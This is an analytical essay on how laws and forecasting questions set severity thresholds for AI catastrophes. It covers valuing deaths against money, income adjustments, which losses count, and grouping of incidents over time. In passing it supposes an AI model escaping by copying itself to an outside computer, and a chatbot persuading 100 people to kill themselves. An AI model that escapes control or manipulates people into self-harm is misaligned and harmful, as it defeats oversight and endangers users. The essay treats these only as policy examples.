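Here u is how much a person values being alive rather than dead, and u′ is how much the same person values one more dollar. The formula comes from trading risk for money. Suppose someone has wealth w and a small chance p of dying. If death counts as zero, their expected well-being is (1 − p) × u(w). Raising p slightly lowers it by u for each unit of added risk, while an extra dollar raises it by about u′. To break even, they need u/u′ dollars per unit of added risk.

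One price per death is hard to apply to large risks because u′, the marginal utility of money, rises as people pay. They can give up luxuries first, but paying most of their money would mean going without food, so each further dollar is harder to part with. A person might pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. At the same rate, removing a 1-in-2 risk would cost $5 million, which they won't pay because they don't have it.

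Martin and Pindyck suggest that people might pay much more than the VSL to avoid certain death, but an estimate cited in their footnotes is much lower than the VSL. Hugonnier and colleagues (2018) used American data on health spending and insurance, and estimated a VSL of about $8.4 million but a willingness to pay only $447,000 to escape certain death.

To handle large disasters, Martin and Pindyck convert deaths into a permanent fall in everyone's consumption. They imagine a disaster that kills a share f of the population at random and leaves the survivors no poorer, then ask what fall in consumption would be equally bad:

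fall = 1 − [1 + s × f × (η − 1)]^(−1/(η − 1))

In this formula, s is the VSL as a multiple of what a person consumes in a lifetime. Martin and Pindyck use 7, near the middle of published estimates. The other number, η, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 2, a dollar is worth four times as much to someone with half the money. The table compares the formula with simple multiplication, in which killing 1% of people is always as bad as taking 7% of everyone's consumption.

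| Share of people killed | Simple multiplication | Formula, η = 2 | Formula, η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 7% | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| 5% | 35% | 26% | 21% |
| 10% | 70% | 41% | 31% |
| 50% | 350% | 78% | 56% |

On these assumptions, one price per death works quite well for catastrophes that kill up to about 1% of a population (3.4 million people in the US), overstating the equivalent loss by no more than 14%. Scale is therefore no reason to avoid pricing deaths in a threshold like Manifold's, which 100 deaths are enough to meet. The error is large when 10% of the population dies, and at 50%, multiplying the price by the number of deaths gives a loss of more than three times everything people have.

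The formula also restores a role for economic damage in definitions of the largest disasters. Someone who sets the threshold at the deaths of 10% of humanity could pair it with a permanent 31% to 41% fall in consumption. A loss of that size is at least imaginable, since the American economy shrank by 29% in the Great Depression, although it later recovered.

But the two kinds of harm no longer simply add. On Martin and Pindyck's assumptions, with η at 2, a disaster that killed 10% of people and permanently cut consumption by 20% would be as bad as a 53% cut alone, rather than the 61% reached by adding the two harms separately. Similarly, in their lower-risk case, they estimate that people would give up about 10% of their consumption to end the threat of pandemics and about 23% to end that of economic collapses, but less than 31% to end both.

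### Spending on AI risk and on asteroids

The VSL is more reliable for deciding how much to spend on making a catastrophe slightly less likely. The package that Shulman and Thornley propose would cut each American's chance of dying by about 0.055 percentage points, which isn't far above the risks in wage studies. Jones extends the method to a much larger risk, a 1% chance of dying from AI. At $10 million per life, removing that risk is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the yearly GDP per person of about $85,000. That figure is more reasonable than it sounds, because the money would protect perhaps 40 years of life and people could pay it over a decade or two.

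Jones then asks how much of its income a society should spend. It should keep going until a dollar spent on safety does only as much good as a dollar of consumption. If x is the share of GDP spent on safety, this gives

x / (1 − x) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. For an average American it is about 180, because $10 million is about 180 times annual consumption of $56,000. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right side is 1.8%.

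In Jones's main scenario, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Jones also tries a shortcut that ignores the falling returns to safety spending and holds the value of a dollar fixed, which gives 40%. Most of the gap comes from the falling returns, which alone bring the answer down to about 21%. The last five points or so arise because each dollar becomes more valuable to people as they give up more consumption.

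Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Tripling the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million raises the best amount from 8.3% to 20.2% of GDP, a less than proportional increase.

Governments actually spend much less than this on threats to everyone. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a response to Jones, works backwards from American spending on asteroid defence:

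1. Without any defence, the yearly chance of a collision fatal to the United States or a large part of it is about 2.4 in a million.
2. NASA's programme has perhaps halved that chance, which over ten years cuts each American's risk by 1.2 in 100,000.
3. Across 340 million people, this saves about 4,100 lives in expectation.
4. The programme cost about $3 billion, or roughly $0.75 million per life.

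Jones's value for a life ten years from now is $7.5 million, ten times as much. Chevalier's estimate is probably somewhat too low, because its 2.4 in a million includes asteroids that could destroy only a city, but the calculation assumes they would kill the whole population. Counting only the asteroids that could end civilisation raises the estimate to about $1.2 million, still far below the official values. The halving is also a guess, as Chevalier says.

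Using either figure as the price of a death in a threshold would be a mistake. In a survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of Americans thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence at all. The low spending may just reflect how hard it is to judge tiny probabilities, or each country's hope that another will pay.

Chevalier also raises the possibility that people see extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, likewise questions whether the two are the same. There is a good argument that extinction is worse, because it also prevents all later lives. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister Andrew Leigh, explains that this depends on a dispute in ethics between the "total view", on which extinction destroys the value of all those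 future lives, and a strict "person-affecting view", on which people who never exist lose nothing. If Jones gives weight to just one future generation the size of today's population, the best level of spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

### Rich and poor countries

Richer people pay more to avoid the same risk, so the VSL rises with income. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* puts the average VSL at about $1 million in low- and middle-income countries. Its chapter *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* gives $8.5 million for the United States.

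Suppose an engineered disease kills 500 people and does no other damage. Under a summed threshold of $1 billion, the American value gives a total of $4.25 billion, so the outbreak is a catastrophe. In a country that uses $1 million per death, the total is $500 million and the outbreak falls below the threshold. Reaching the threshold takes 118 deaths at the American value and 1,000 at the lower one.

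Most countries have few studies of their own, so analysts adapt values from elsewhere, a practice that Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Valuing Global Safety Topic Note #3* (2026) calls value transfer. A common formula is

local VSL = US VSL × (local income / US income)^e

The exponent e is the income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. American agencies usually assume 0.4 to 0.6 for growth in American incomes. Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, warn that these elasticities seem nonsensical for much poorer populations. For example, if a country has a hundredth of American income, about $850 per person, and the American VSL is $10 million, an e of 0.5 gives a local value of $1 million, or almost 1,200 years of income. An e of 1 gives $100,000, or about 118 years of income, the same ratio as in the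 United States. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, find an elasticity of about 0.55 in richer countries and 1.0 in poorer ones.

These estimates also cause trouble for the theory of large disasters. From VSL = u/u′, Lashkari derives

e = η + 1 / (value of a life-year ÷ yearly consumption)

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) puts the value of a year of American life at about $250,000, roughly six times yearly consumption. An elasticity between 0.5 and 1 then implies an η of only about 0.3 to 0.8, well below the 2 to 4 in the table above. With η at 0.5, a disaster that killed 10% of people would be as bad as a 58% fall in consumption. Simple multiplication gives 70%, which still overstates the loss, but by much less. Martin and Pindyck acknowledge the conflict between these ranges of η, and it makes any exact consumption equivalent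 for mass deaths doubtful.

The OECD recommends national values per death, even for policies that affect several countries, but says that a common value may be justified so that similar deaths get similar consideration. The main reason for national values is that if a poor country used the American value to decide how much to spend on road safety, it would have less left for clinics and schools, which its citizens might need more. A severity threshold measures how bad an event is and doesn't allocate spending, so it would be odd for that measure to depend on which country the victims lived in. In 1995, government delegates to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change protested against a draft that valued deaths in rich countries many times higher than deaths in poor ones.

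The case for using one world value in a definition of catastrophe is strong, and Manifold's $10 million already applies to everyone, but the right number is less clear. Scaling $10 million down to the world's average income, with e at 1, gives about $1.7 million. At that price, almost 590 deaths equal $1 billion, and the deaths of a tenth of humanity still equal about 12 years of world output.

Using a single value for every death also leaves economic losses unadjusted for wealth. Losing $10,000 does far more harm to a typical family in Malawi than to one in Switzerland, but a summed threshold counts both losses equally.

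### Turning dollars into years of life

The economist Ilan Noy addresses this by converting in the opposite direction. In *A Global Comprehensive Measure of the Impact of Natural Hazards and Disasters* (2016), he expresses all the harm from a disaster in life-years, adding three amounts:

- For each person killed, the years between their age at death and a standard life expectancy.
- For the people injured or otherwise affected, their number × 3 years × 0.054. The 0.054 is a weight, from the World Health Organization's work on disability, for how much worse their lives are in that time.
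- For damage, a quarter of the cost divided by GDP per person. Dividing by GDP per person gives the years of effort needed to replace what people lost, and Noy counts only a quarter because people spend most of their time on things other than work.

The table shows the size of a hypothetical disaster in the United States and in a country where GDP per person is $2,500. In both cases, the disaster kills 60 people with an average of 40 years left to live, affects 10,000 others and does $0.5 billion of damage.

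| | United States | Poorer country |
|---|---|---|
| 60 deaths | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| 10,000 people affected | 1,620 | 1,620 |
| $0.5 billion of damage | 1,471 | 50,000 |
| Total life-years | 5,491 | 54,020 |

The deaths count equally in both countries, but the damage counts 34 times as much in the poorer one. Using Noy's measure, the United Nations found in its 2015 assessment of disaster risk that disasters caused the loss of about 42 million life-years annually from 1980 to 2012, and that more than 80% of the loss fell on low- and middle-income countries.

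Noy's index still puts a price on each death. It treats a death that takes away 40 years of life as equal to 160 years of GDP per person, which is $13.6 million in the United States and $400,000 in the poorer country. The American figure is close to the $14.2 million that the Department of Transportation uses, so within the United States the index treats deaths and damage much as a summed threshold with an official VSL would. The two methods differ mainly in comparisons between countries. If the limit were 4,000 life-years, or 100 deaths, damage alone would reach it at $1.36 billion in the United States but at only $40 million in the poorer country. Many people would consider $40 million in damage too small to be a catastrophe in any country.

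Life-years also weight deaths by age, so the death of a 20-year-old counts for several times as much as that of an 80-year-old. The OECD advises against adjusting the VSL in this way because doing so is so controversial. Switching to life-years also doesn't help with the problem of scale. A full year of world output equals about 2 billion life-years, while the deaths of a tenth of humanity would amount to 33 billion.

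### Whether lives and money can share a measure

Some critics object to any conversion between deaths and money, whatever the rate. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. Pricing is a way of valuing commodities, which people can properly use and trade, whereas persons are owed respect. Anderson also disputes the evidence from wages. A miner may take a dangerous job because the family needs the money, and that choice is evidence of the miner's sense of duty but very weak evidence of what the miner's life is worth.

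The economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling make a related argument in *Priceless* (2004). They say life isn't the kind of thing that has a price, because nobody can buy the right to kill another person. They add that what people pay to avoid a small risk is the value of avoiding that risk, and that analysts who multiply it up and call it the value of a life are confusing two different things. They would prefer officials to consider deaths, money and fairness side by side, which is closer to a graded scale than to a sum.

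Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, defends the practice in *Valuing Life* (2014) by largely accepting the second point. He argues that agencies are putting a price on small risks, as people do themselves when they decide not to pay for a safer car. Refusing to name a figure doesn't avoid the trade-off because, as the OECD also argues, every decision about safety implies some value for a life, and the implied values vary widely when nobody states them.

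That is a convincing defence of the VSL in regulation, but a weaker defence of a summed threshold, which has to describe deaths rather than risks. The philosopher John Broome identified the problem in *Trying to Value a Life* (1978), using the example of a construction project that will kill one person in a large town. If nobody knows who will die, each resident might accept a few dollars for the tiny risk, and the project looks worthwhile. If the victim's name is known, as names are after a disaster, that person would refuse any sum. The death is the same in both cases, so Broome argued that a price which depends on ignorance can't measure how bad it is.

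In *Weighing Lives* (2004), Broome weighs lives by comparing the well-being they contain under different outcomes, leaving aside what anyone would pay. This makes trade-offs possible in principle, but it doesn't provide a ready number for setting a threshold.

The philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes incommensurability from incomparability. Two things are incommensurable if no common unit measures both, and incomparable if nobody can truly say how they compare. Incommensurable things can still be comparable. Fifty deaths are plainly worse than a $1,000 loss, even if deaths and dollars share no unit.

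Comparisons between closer cases are harder. Suppose someone can't say whether 50 deaths or a $1 billion loss is worse. If the two were exactly equal, taking $1,000 off the loss would make the deaths the worse outcome. But most people would still be unsure, so the two aren't exactly equal. Chang calls such cases "on a par". In a collection of essays that Chang edited in 1997, Broome instead explained them by saying that "worse than" is vague here, in the way that "bald" is.

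Under either explanation, a threshold has a range of reasonable prices to draw on and no single correct one. Suppose the range is $5 million to $20 million per death. A disaster with 60 deaths and $0.5 billion of damage then totals between $0.8 billion and $1.7 billion, so whether it exceeds a $1 billion limit depends on the price chosen. A disaster with 99 deaths and $0.99 billion of damage exceeds the limit at every price in the range. Bostrom and Ćirković left a wide band of disasters undecided in their definition, which is arguably more accurate than drawing a line. A law can't leave events undecided, so legislators would have to pick a price from the range and accept that it is partly arbitrary.

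### Many deaths at once

A constant price also makes 1,000 deaths in one event exactly as bad as 1,000 deaths in separate accidents. This may understate the harm of the single event. A town that loses a third of its people in a day may also lose its doctors, teachers and whole families, and the survivors may never rebuild it. The argument for a constant price is that each victim loses just as much in either case.

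A threshold could include an aversion to mass death by replacing the number of deaths, N, with N^a, where a is more than 1. If a is 1.2, then 1,000 deaths in one event count as about 4,000. Dutch guidelines on industrial hazards also give extra weight to large accidents. They treat an accident with at least 10 deaths as acceptable up to once in 100,000 years, but one with at least 100 deaths must be 100 times rarer, at most once in 10 million years.

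The public doesn't seem to share this attitude. In *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion* (2010), Christoph Rheinberger asked ordinary people and hazard experts to choose between risks that would kill from 1 to 100 people. Neither group gave extra weight to the larger accidents. Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes had found much the same in a 1995 study of the London Underground. People valued preventing a death there about 50% more than preventing one on the roads because passengers have less control over the risk, and the chance of many deaths at once added little.

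Some experiments find that people care less about each death as the numbers grow. David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. Few people would defend that difference if they saw both answers together, so it looks more like a failure to grasp large numbers than a considered judgement that later deaths matter less. It isn't a reason to lower the price per death in large disasters.

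Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff argued in 1984 that no formula based on the death toll would work, because the wider effects of an accident depend on what people learn from it. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody at the time but transformed the American nuclear industry. For ordinary disasters, it therefore seems best to leave *a* at 1 and count wider effects separately.

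Extinction may be an exception. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter thought the step from 80% to everyone was a bigger loss than the step from no catastrophe to 80%. When the question described a very good long-term future for the survivors, about three-quarters thought so.

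## Which losses and which deaths enter the count

Whether a disaster reaches a $1 billion threshold can depend on which losses are counted. One person might count only wrecked equipment and stolen money, while another also includes lost sales and lower share prices. The death toll can also depend on whether officials count people who die months later.

### Share prices after DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek launched a free AI assistant that it said was far cheaper than its rivals, and investors worried that the leading American companies would lose their dominance. On January 27, the chipmaker Nvidia lost $593 billion of its market value, a one-day record for any company (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*). Shares in TSMC, another chipmaker, fell more than 15%, and those in its supplier ASML fell nearly 8%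 (Fortune, 2025). American shares lost more than $1 trillion in total (The Express Tribune, *Tech wipeout erases $1 trillion*, 2025).

Leaving aside whether AI caused the DeepSeek fall in the sense each rule requires, the amount that counts ranges from nothing to $1 trillion, depending on the rule. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, excludes any loss in the value of equity, meaning shares in companies. The New York State Legislature put the same exclusion in the amended RAISE Act, so none of the fall counts under either law.

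Manifold's $1 billion question "generally" excludes stock market swings, such as a drop in a company's shares because its AI said something embarrassing, or a crash that soon reverses, like the American "flash crash" of 2010. The DeepSeek fall matches neither example, but the general exclusion almost certainly covers it.

The Metaculus question refers only to "economic damage", and the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own question refers to "damages". If share values count, Nvidia's loss alone was almost six times the institute's $100 billion threshold. Another question on Manifold, about AI systems that escape control in 2026, explicitly includes "economic harm from market disruptions" and has a threshold of $100 million. A 1% fall in the share price of a company worth $3 trillion is a loss of $30 billion, or 300 times that threshold.

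Excluding share values seems right. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, and no factory stopped working on January 27. Cheaper AI would also help the people who buy it, even if it hurt Nvidia. The shares recovered, and in July 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion. Including share values could also count the same loss twice. If a cyberattack destroys a $2 billion factory and the owner's shares fall by $2 billion, adding the two would record a $2 billion loss as $4 billion.

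The wording of the state laws leaves a gap because bonds and cryptocurrencies aren't equity. If a cyberattack cut the price of bitcoin by a tenth, owners would still have the same number of coins. Lawyers could argue about whether the lost value is damage to property, and the equity exclusion wouldn't settle the matter.

### A theft that is also a transfer

On October 29, 2026, hackers took $6.3 billion in digital currency within minutes from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026).

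The $6.3 billion isn't a final loss, since it includes roughly $3 billion that Binance said was already frozen (EconoTimes, *Binance Puts Breach Impact at $6.3 Billion, Including Frozen Assets*, 2026). Greig's *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (2026) put the frozen amount at $2.7 billion two weeks after the theft. A court had authorized American authorities to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of that. Binance also repaid its customers in full from its own reserves, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Binance возместила своим клиентам похищенные хакерами $6,3 млрд* (2026).

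| What someone counts | Loss |
|---|---|
| Everything the hackers took | $6.3 billion |
| The same, minus what American authorities can seize or restrain | about $5.1 billion |
| The same, minus everything frozen | about $3.6 billion |
| What customers lost after Binance repaid them | nothing |

California's law would count the theft, again leaving aside the role of AI. SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible", which should cover digital currency, and theft is one of the acts it lists. Even the $3.6 billion figure is well over the law's limit. New York's law has the same wording. The repayment doesn't reduce the total, because it only moved the loss from the customers to Binance.

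A smaller theft would be harder to classify. If hackers take $1.5 billion and exchanges freeze $0.8 billion of it, the loss is over the $1 billion threshold before subtracting the frozen money, but only $0.7 billion afterwards. SB 53 has no rule about recovered property, and a developer with 15 days to report might not know how much the owners will get back.

It's also unclear whether someone has lost property when a thief copies it. If a model escaped by copying itself to an outside computer, its developer would still have the original. The copy might make the original much less valuable, but that isn't obviously a "loss of" the model.

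A theft mostly transfers wealth, because the thief gains what the victim loses. The coins stolen from Binance still exist, unlike factories destroyed in a fire. An economist could therefore say that the theft did much less than $6.3 billion of "economic damage", the term Metaculus uses. Most forecasters would probably count the full amount anyway.

Manifold's wording is ambiguous. Its title refers to "losses", and Binance certainly had one. But its rules exclude a market crash that is "zero-sum" and temporary, which suggests that the question's creator cares about losses to society. The theft is roughly zero-sum but not temporary, so it probably counts.

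Subtracting the thief's gain from the victim's loss would be a mistake in a law about catastrophes, because no theft could then count, however large, and money for North Korea's weapons programme would offset the harm to Binance. The thieves also gain less than the victim loses, because this group usually sells what it steals to money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, according to a researcher quoted by Greig. But a ranking of disasters by size shouldn't count a theft and a fire of equal value equally, so it would be better to list stolen and destroyed property separately.

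Customers also withdrew a net $4.72 billion after the theft, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack* (2026). This does not add to the $6.3 billion, because the customers were moving their own money. Withdrawals cause a loss only if they force an exchange to close or to sell assets cheaply.

### Direct and indirect losses

A direct loss falls on the victim of an event, such as the cost of repairs or the income lost while its systems are down. An indirect loss falls on other people, such as customers and suppliers. Suppose a cyberattack closes a large port for two weeks:

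- The port spends $0.2 billion on repairs.
- It loses $0.5 billion of income.
- Factories that are waiting for parts lose $1.8 billion of production.
- The factories later make up $0.9 billion of that by working overtime.

The property damage is $0.2 billion and the direct loss is $0.7 billion. Including the factories raises the total to $2.5 billion, or $1.6 billion after they catch up (ignoring overtime costs). With a threshold of $1 billion, the attack is a catastrophe only if indirect losses count.

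Estimates for real outages vary just as much. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, an insurance company, put the direct loss to America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. CyberCube, which models cyber risks for insurers, expected insurers to pay between $0.4 billion and $1.5 billion. The two companies measured different losses, and neither figure includes uninsured losses at small businesses. Parametrix's estimate is well above a $1 billion threshold, while CyberCube's range includes values on both sides of it.

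One trader on Manifold suggested that the outage might already have satisfied the conditions of the $1 billion question, if a chatbot wrote the faulty code. Someone replied by questioning whether AI would be to blame, but did not question whether the losses were large enough. The question's examples also include a cyberattack that takes down a service like Gmail. Such an attack might damage no property, so the creator evidently means to count lost business.

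The California and New York laws might not count the losses from the 2024 computer crashes. Most of the computers worked again after a repair, and a cancelled flight or a missed sale isn't clearly property that somebody owned and lost. A court might accept that lost income is a loss of intangible property, but the laws don't mention it. This matters for cyberattacks, which are among the main threats these laws cover and many of which do harm mainly by stopping work.

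Indirect losses are hard to measure and easy to count twice, which is the usual objection to including them. If a carmaker loses $100 million of sales and its suppliers lose $60 million because it buys fewer parts, the total loss is $100 million, not $160 million, because the carmaker saved the $60 million it would have spent on parts. Analysts can avoid counting twice by including only the value that each company adds. That takes time, which is a good reason to use direct losses to meet a reporting deadline and wait for the full estimate before ranking the event.

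### Lost jobs

Job losses are even less like property damage. If AI replaces a million workers who each earned $60,000 a year, they lose $60 billion in annual wages but no property. Output might stay the same or rise, because AI now does the work. As with a theft, much of the money goes to other people, namely employers and their customers, although nobody has broken the law.

The OECD, which monitors news about AI harms, groups economic and property losses under one heading. Its *Economists and Tech Leaders Warn of AI-Driven Economic Disruption and Job Losses* (2026) files predicted layoffs under "Economic/Property" harm and classes them as a hazard rather than an incident because the losses haven't happened yet.

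The graded scale from MIT and the University of Queensland doesn't make clear whether lost wages count. Its table has separate columns for property damage and financial loss, and lost wages fit easily under financial loss. But MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarises the top level as "more than USD $100 billion in damage", which seems less likely to include wages. If lost wages counted, the layoffs, at $60 billion a year, would pass that level within two years.

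Counting lost jobs toward a catastrophe threshold would make the threshold hard to interpret. An economy can lose millions of jobs and gain as many in the same year, so the total in lost wages would depend on which losses people attributed to AI and how long the workers took to find new work. Mass unemployment could still be a disaster, but a separate measure, such as the unemployment rate, would describe it better.

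### Injuries and delayed deaths

Counting serious injuries, as California and New York do, adds people to the total and lets officials decide sooner whether an event was a catastrophe. The Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986 killed about 30 people within months, which is below a threshold of 50 deaths. But doctors diagnosed 134 people with acute radiation sickness, enough to pass a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies and governments estimated that up to 4,000 people might eventually die from the accident. If only deaths counted, officials might have had to wait years to learn whether the accident passed the threshold, or rely on a forecast.

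SB 53 doesn't define "serious injury". The law uses "bodily injury" in its rule about loss of control, and "serious physical injury" in its rule that developers must warn the authorities of an imminent danger within 24 hours. The definition of catastrophic risk uses neither "bodily" nor "physical", so it might include psychological injury. If a model extorted money from hundreds of people and left 60 of them with severe trauma, whether the event counted could depend on whether psychological injury is included.

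Deaths are also hard to count when nobody can name the victims. When a patient's oxygen machine stops in a long power cut, for example, doctors may record only lung disease. Researchers estimate the total by comparing the number of deaths with the number they would normally expect:

excess deaths = actual deaths − expected deaths

The two methods can give very different results. After Hurricane Maria cut off power across Puerto Rico in 2017, the official death toll was 64 for almost a year. Researchers at George Washington University later estimated 2,975 excess deaths, and a Harvard survey estimated 4,645, with a range of 793 to 8,498. A threshold of 100 deaths would exclude the hurricane if the official toll were used, but include it under either later estimate.

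Excess deaths, however, are a poor measure for events near a limit of 50 or 100 deaths. In a country where 10,000 people normally die each week, chance alone typically raises or lowers the count by about 100 (the square root of 10,000), and flu or hot weather can change it much more. A cyberattack that killed 100 people across the country would not stand out in the national figures. Officials would have to examine individual deaths or look only at the hospitals that lost their computer systems.

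Reporting laws should probably start with confirmed deaths and injuries and require developers to revise the figure later. SB 53 lets developers amend their reports but doesn't require them to. Forecasting questions need a firmer rule, because traders want to know whether the official toll or a study published two years later will settle a question.

### Single incidents, three days and running totals

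These counts also depend on which harms are counted together. In *What could small scale disasters from AI look like*, an online discussion about how to word the Metaculus question, one reply raised the example of MCAS, the flight-control software involved in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 189 and 157 people, so each passed a limit of 100 deaths on its own. If each crash had killed 60 people, the total would have reached 100 only if the two were counted together, even though the same software contributed to both.

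California, New York and Manifold's $1 billion question all count only the harm from a single incident. But one of the question's examples, the chatbot that persuades 100 people to kill themselves, looks more like 100 incidents, unless one conversation causes all the deaths. The example suggests that the creator would treat repeated harm from one faulty chatbot as a single incident, which is a much broader reading than the rule's wording implies.

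Carlini's question uses a three-day window, and its rules, as Manifold reproduces them, add together all the deaths for which self-driving cars are at fault. The question is one of about 30 in a questionnaire from *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024), designed to get people to make predictions that events could prove wrong. The short window helps with this because nobody has to decide whether two accidents are part of the same incident.

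Road accidents kill about 1.19 million people a year worldwide, or roughly 9,800 every three days. If one self-driving system replaced every human driver and was ten times safer, about 980 people would still die every three days. Carlini's question would count those deaths together, even though the system would be saving more than a million lives a year. Under a single-incident rule, each crash would count separately, and its death toll would be small.

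Manifold's *Will there be more than 1 year of more than 100 attributable* uses a running total. Its clock starts at the 100th death that people attribute to AI agents, however long the deaths take to accumulate. It asks whether more than a year will then pass before an event that kills a billion people. Rob Bensinger asked in a comment whether 100 deaths from AI medical errors over months or years would be enough. The answer was no, because humans currently take responsibility for such errors. The total would therefore exclude a slow harm that it seems designed to include.

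The table shows how the three ways of grouping treat some steady harms, assuming AI caused all of them. The cybercrime figure is the FBI's total for 2025, about twice the 2022 total.

| Steady harm | Largest single incident | Any three days | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime costing $21 billion a year | one fraud or theft | about $170 million | passes $1 billion in under three weeks |
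| Self-driving cars that are ten times safer than people | one crash | about 980 deaths | passes 100 deaths within eight hours |
| A medical system that kills two people a week | one or two deaths | about one death | reaches 100 deaths in 50 weeks |

A single-incident rule leaves out all three harms, unless one fraud or crash is enormous. A three-day window counts only very frequent harms. A running total with no end date includes too much, because any continuing harm will eventually reach the limit. Even a harm that killed one person a year would reach 100 deaths in a century.

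A yearly limit would be a reasonable compromise for slow harms. It would count the cybercrime and the medical errors, but not a harm that killed one person a year. It would also count the deaths from the self-driving cars, so officials would need to compare them with the deaths human drivers would have caused.

Longer windows can still miss slow disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's test is whether 10% of humanity dies within five years. A disease that killed 1% of humanity every year for 15 years would kill about 14% in total but only about 5% in any five years, so it would not meet the test even if ordinary deaths were included.

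### Inflation

A limit in dollars also falls over time unless someone adjusts it. If prices rise at a rate i each year, a fixed limit L is worth L / (1 + i)^t in today's money after t years. For $1 billion, ten years and 3% inflation:

$1,000,000,000 / 1.03¹⁰ ≈ $744 million

By then, inflation alone would push a disaster that would cost $750 million at today's prices past a $1 billion limit. To keep the limit constant in real terms, legislators would have to raise it to about $1.34 billion. The effect is larger for longer forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about harm events runs to the end of 2050, when $100 billion would be worth about $49 billion in today's money at the same rate of inflation.

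The Metaculus question adjusts for inflation by setting its threshold at $1 billion in 2021 dollars. American prices have risen by more than 20% since then, so the threshold is already about $1.2 billion in current dollars. At 3% inflation, it would be about $1.4 billion by the end of 2031, when the question closes. A cyberattack that destroyed $1.2 billion of property that year would meet the damage threshold in California's law but not the one in the Metaculus question.

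California could copy this approach by stating in the law which year's prices to use. The yearly review that SB 53 requires could adjust the $500 million revenue threshold for inflation, but it doesn't cover the $1 billion damage threshold.

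## How the same events fare under different thresholds

Five invented disasters show where the designs give different results. The comparison covers only severity, so it assumes that AI caused each disaster, that each is a single incident, and that nothing else in a rule's wording excludes it.

- An explosion at a chemical plant kills 45 people, leaves nobody else seriously hurt and does $0.95 billion of damage.
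- A poison gas attack kills 300 people and damages almost nothing.
- A software failure stops businesses across a country for several days and costs $20 billion. Nobody dies, and the computers work again afterwards.
- A longer failure of the same kind costs $150 billion.
- An epidemic kills 500,000 people and does $5 billion of damage.

| Event | SB 53 | OpenAI, "severe harm" | Forecasting Research Institute, "harm event" | MIT and Queensland, "catastrophic" | Sum at $10 million per death | 10% of humanity |
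|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Limits* | *more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of property* | *thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars* | *50 deaths or $100 billion* | *more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion* | *$1 billion in total* | *830 million deaths* |
| Explosion | no | no | no | no | yes ($1.4 billion) | no |
| Gas attack | yes | no | yes | no | yes ($3 billion) | no |
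| $20 billion outage | unclear | no | no | no | yes | no |
| $150 billion outage | unclear | probably not | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Epidemic | yes | yes | yes | no | yes ($5 trillion) | no |

All five events meet the summed threshold, but none meets the 10% rule. Even the epidemic would have to be 1,660 times as deadly to kill a tenth of humanity. Each of the other four rules covers a different set of events.

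### Why the rules disagree

Only the rule that adds deaths and damage together counts the explosion. The 45 deaths add $450 million to the damage, for a total of $1.4 billion. The explosion is six people short of the casualty limit in California's SB 53 and just over $50 million short of its property damage limit. In practice, SB 53 would probably count most explosions of this size, because it includes serious injuries and explosions usually hurt more people than they kill. Six serious injuries on top of the 45 deaths would be enough. The Forecasting Research Institute counts deaths but not injuries, so its rule would exclude the explosion even if 500 people had been badly burnt.

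The institute's rule includes the gas attack but leaves out the $20 billion outage. At $10 million per death, that outage is as bad as 2,000 deaths, or nearly seven gas attacks.

California's SB 53 covers the two outages only if a court would treat lost business as lost property. Otherwise, it counts a $1.1 billion warehouse fire as a catastrophe but not a $150 billion outage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to "property damages or losses", which could include lost income. If it does, the framework covers outages that SB 53 might not.

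The larger outage is also a borderline case under OpenAI's definition of severe harm. "Hundreds of billions" normally means at least $200 billion, but someone who reads it as a rough order of magnitude could include $150 billion.

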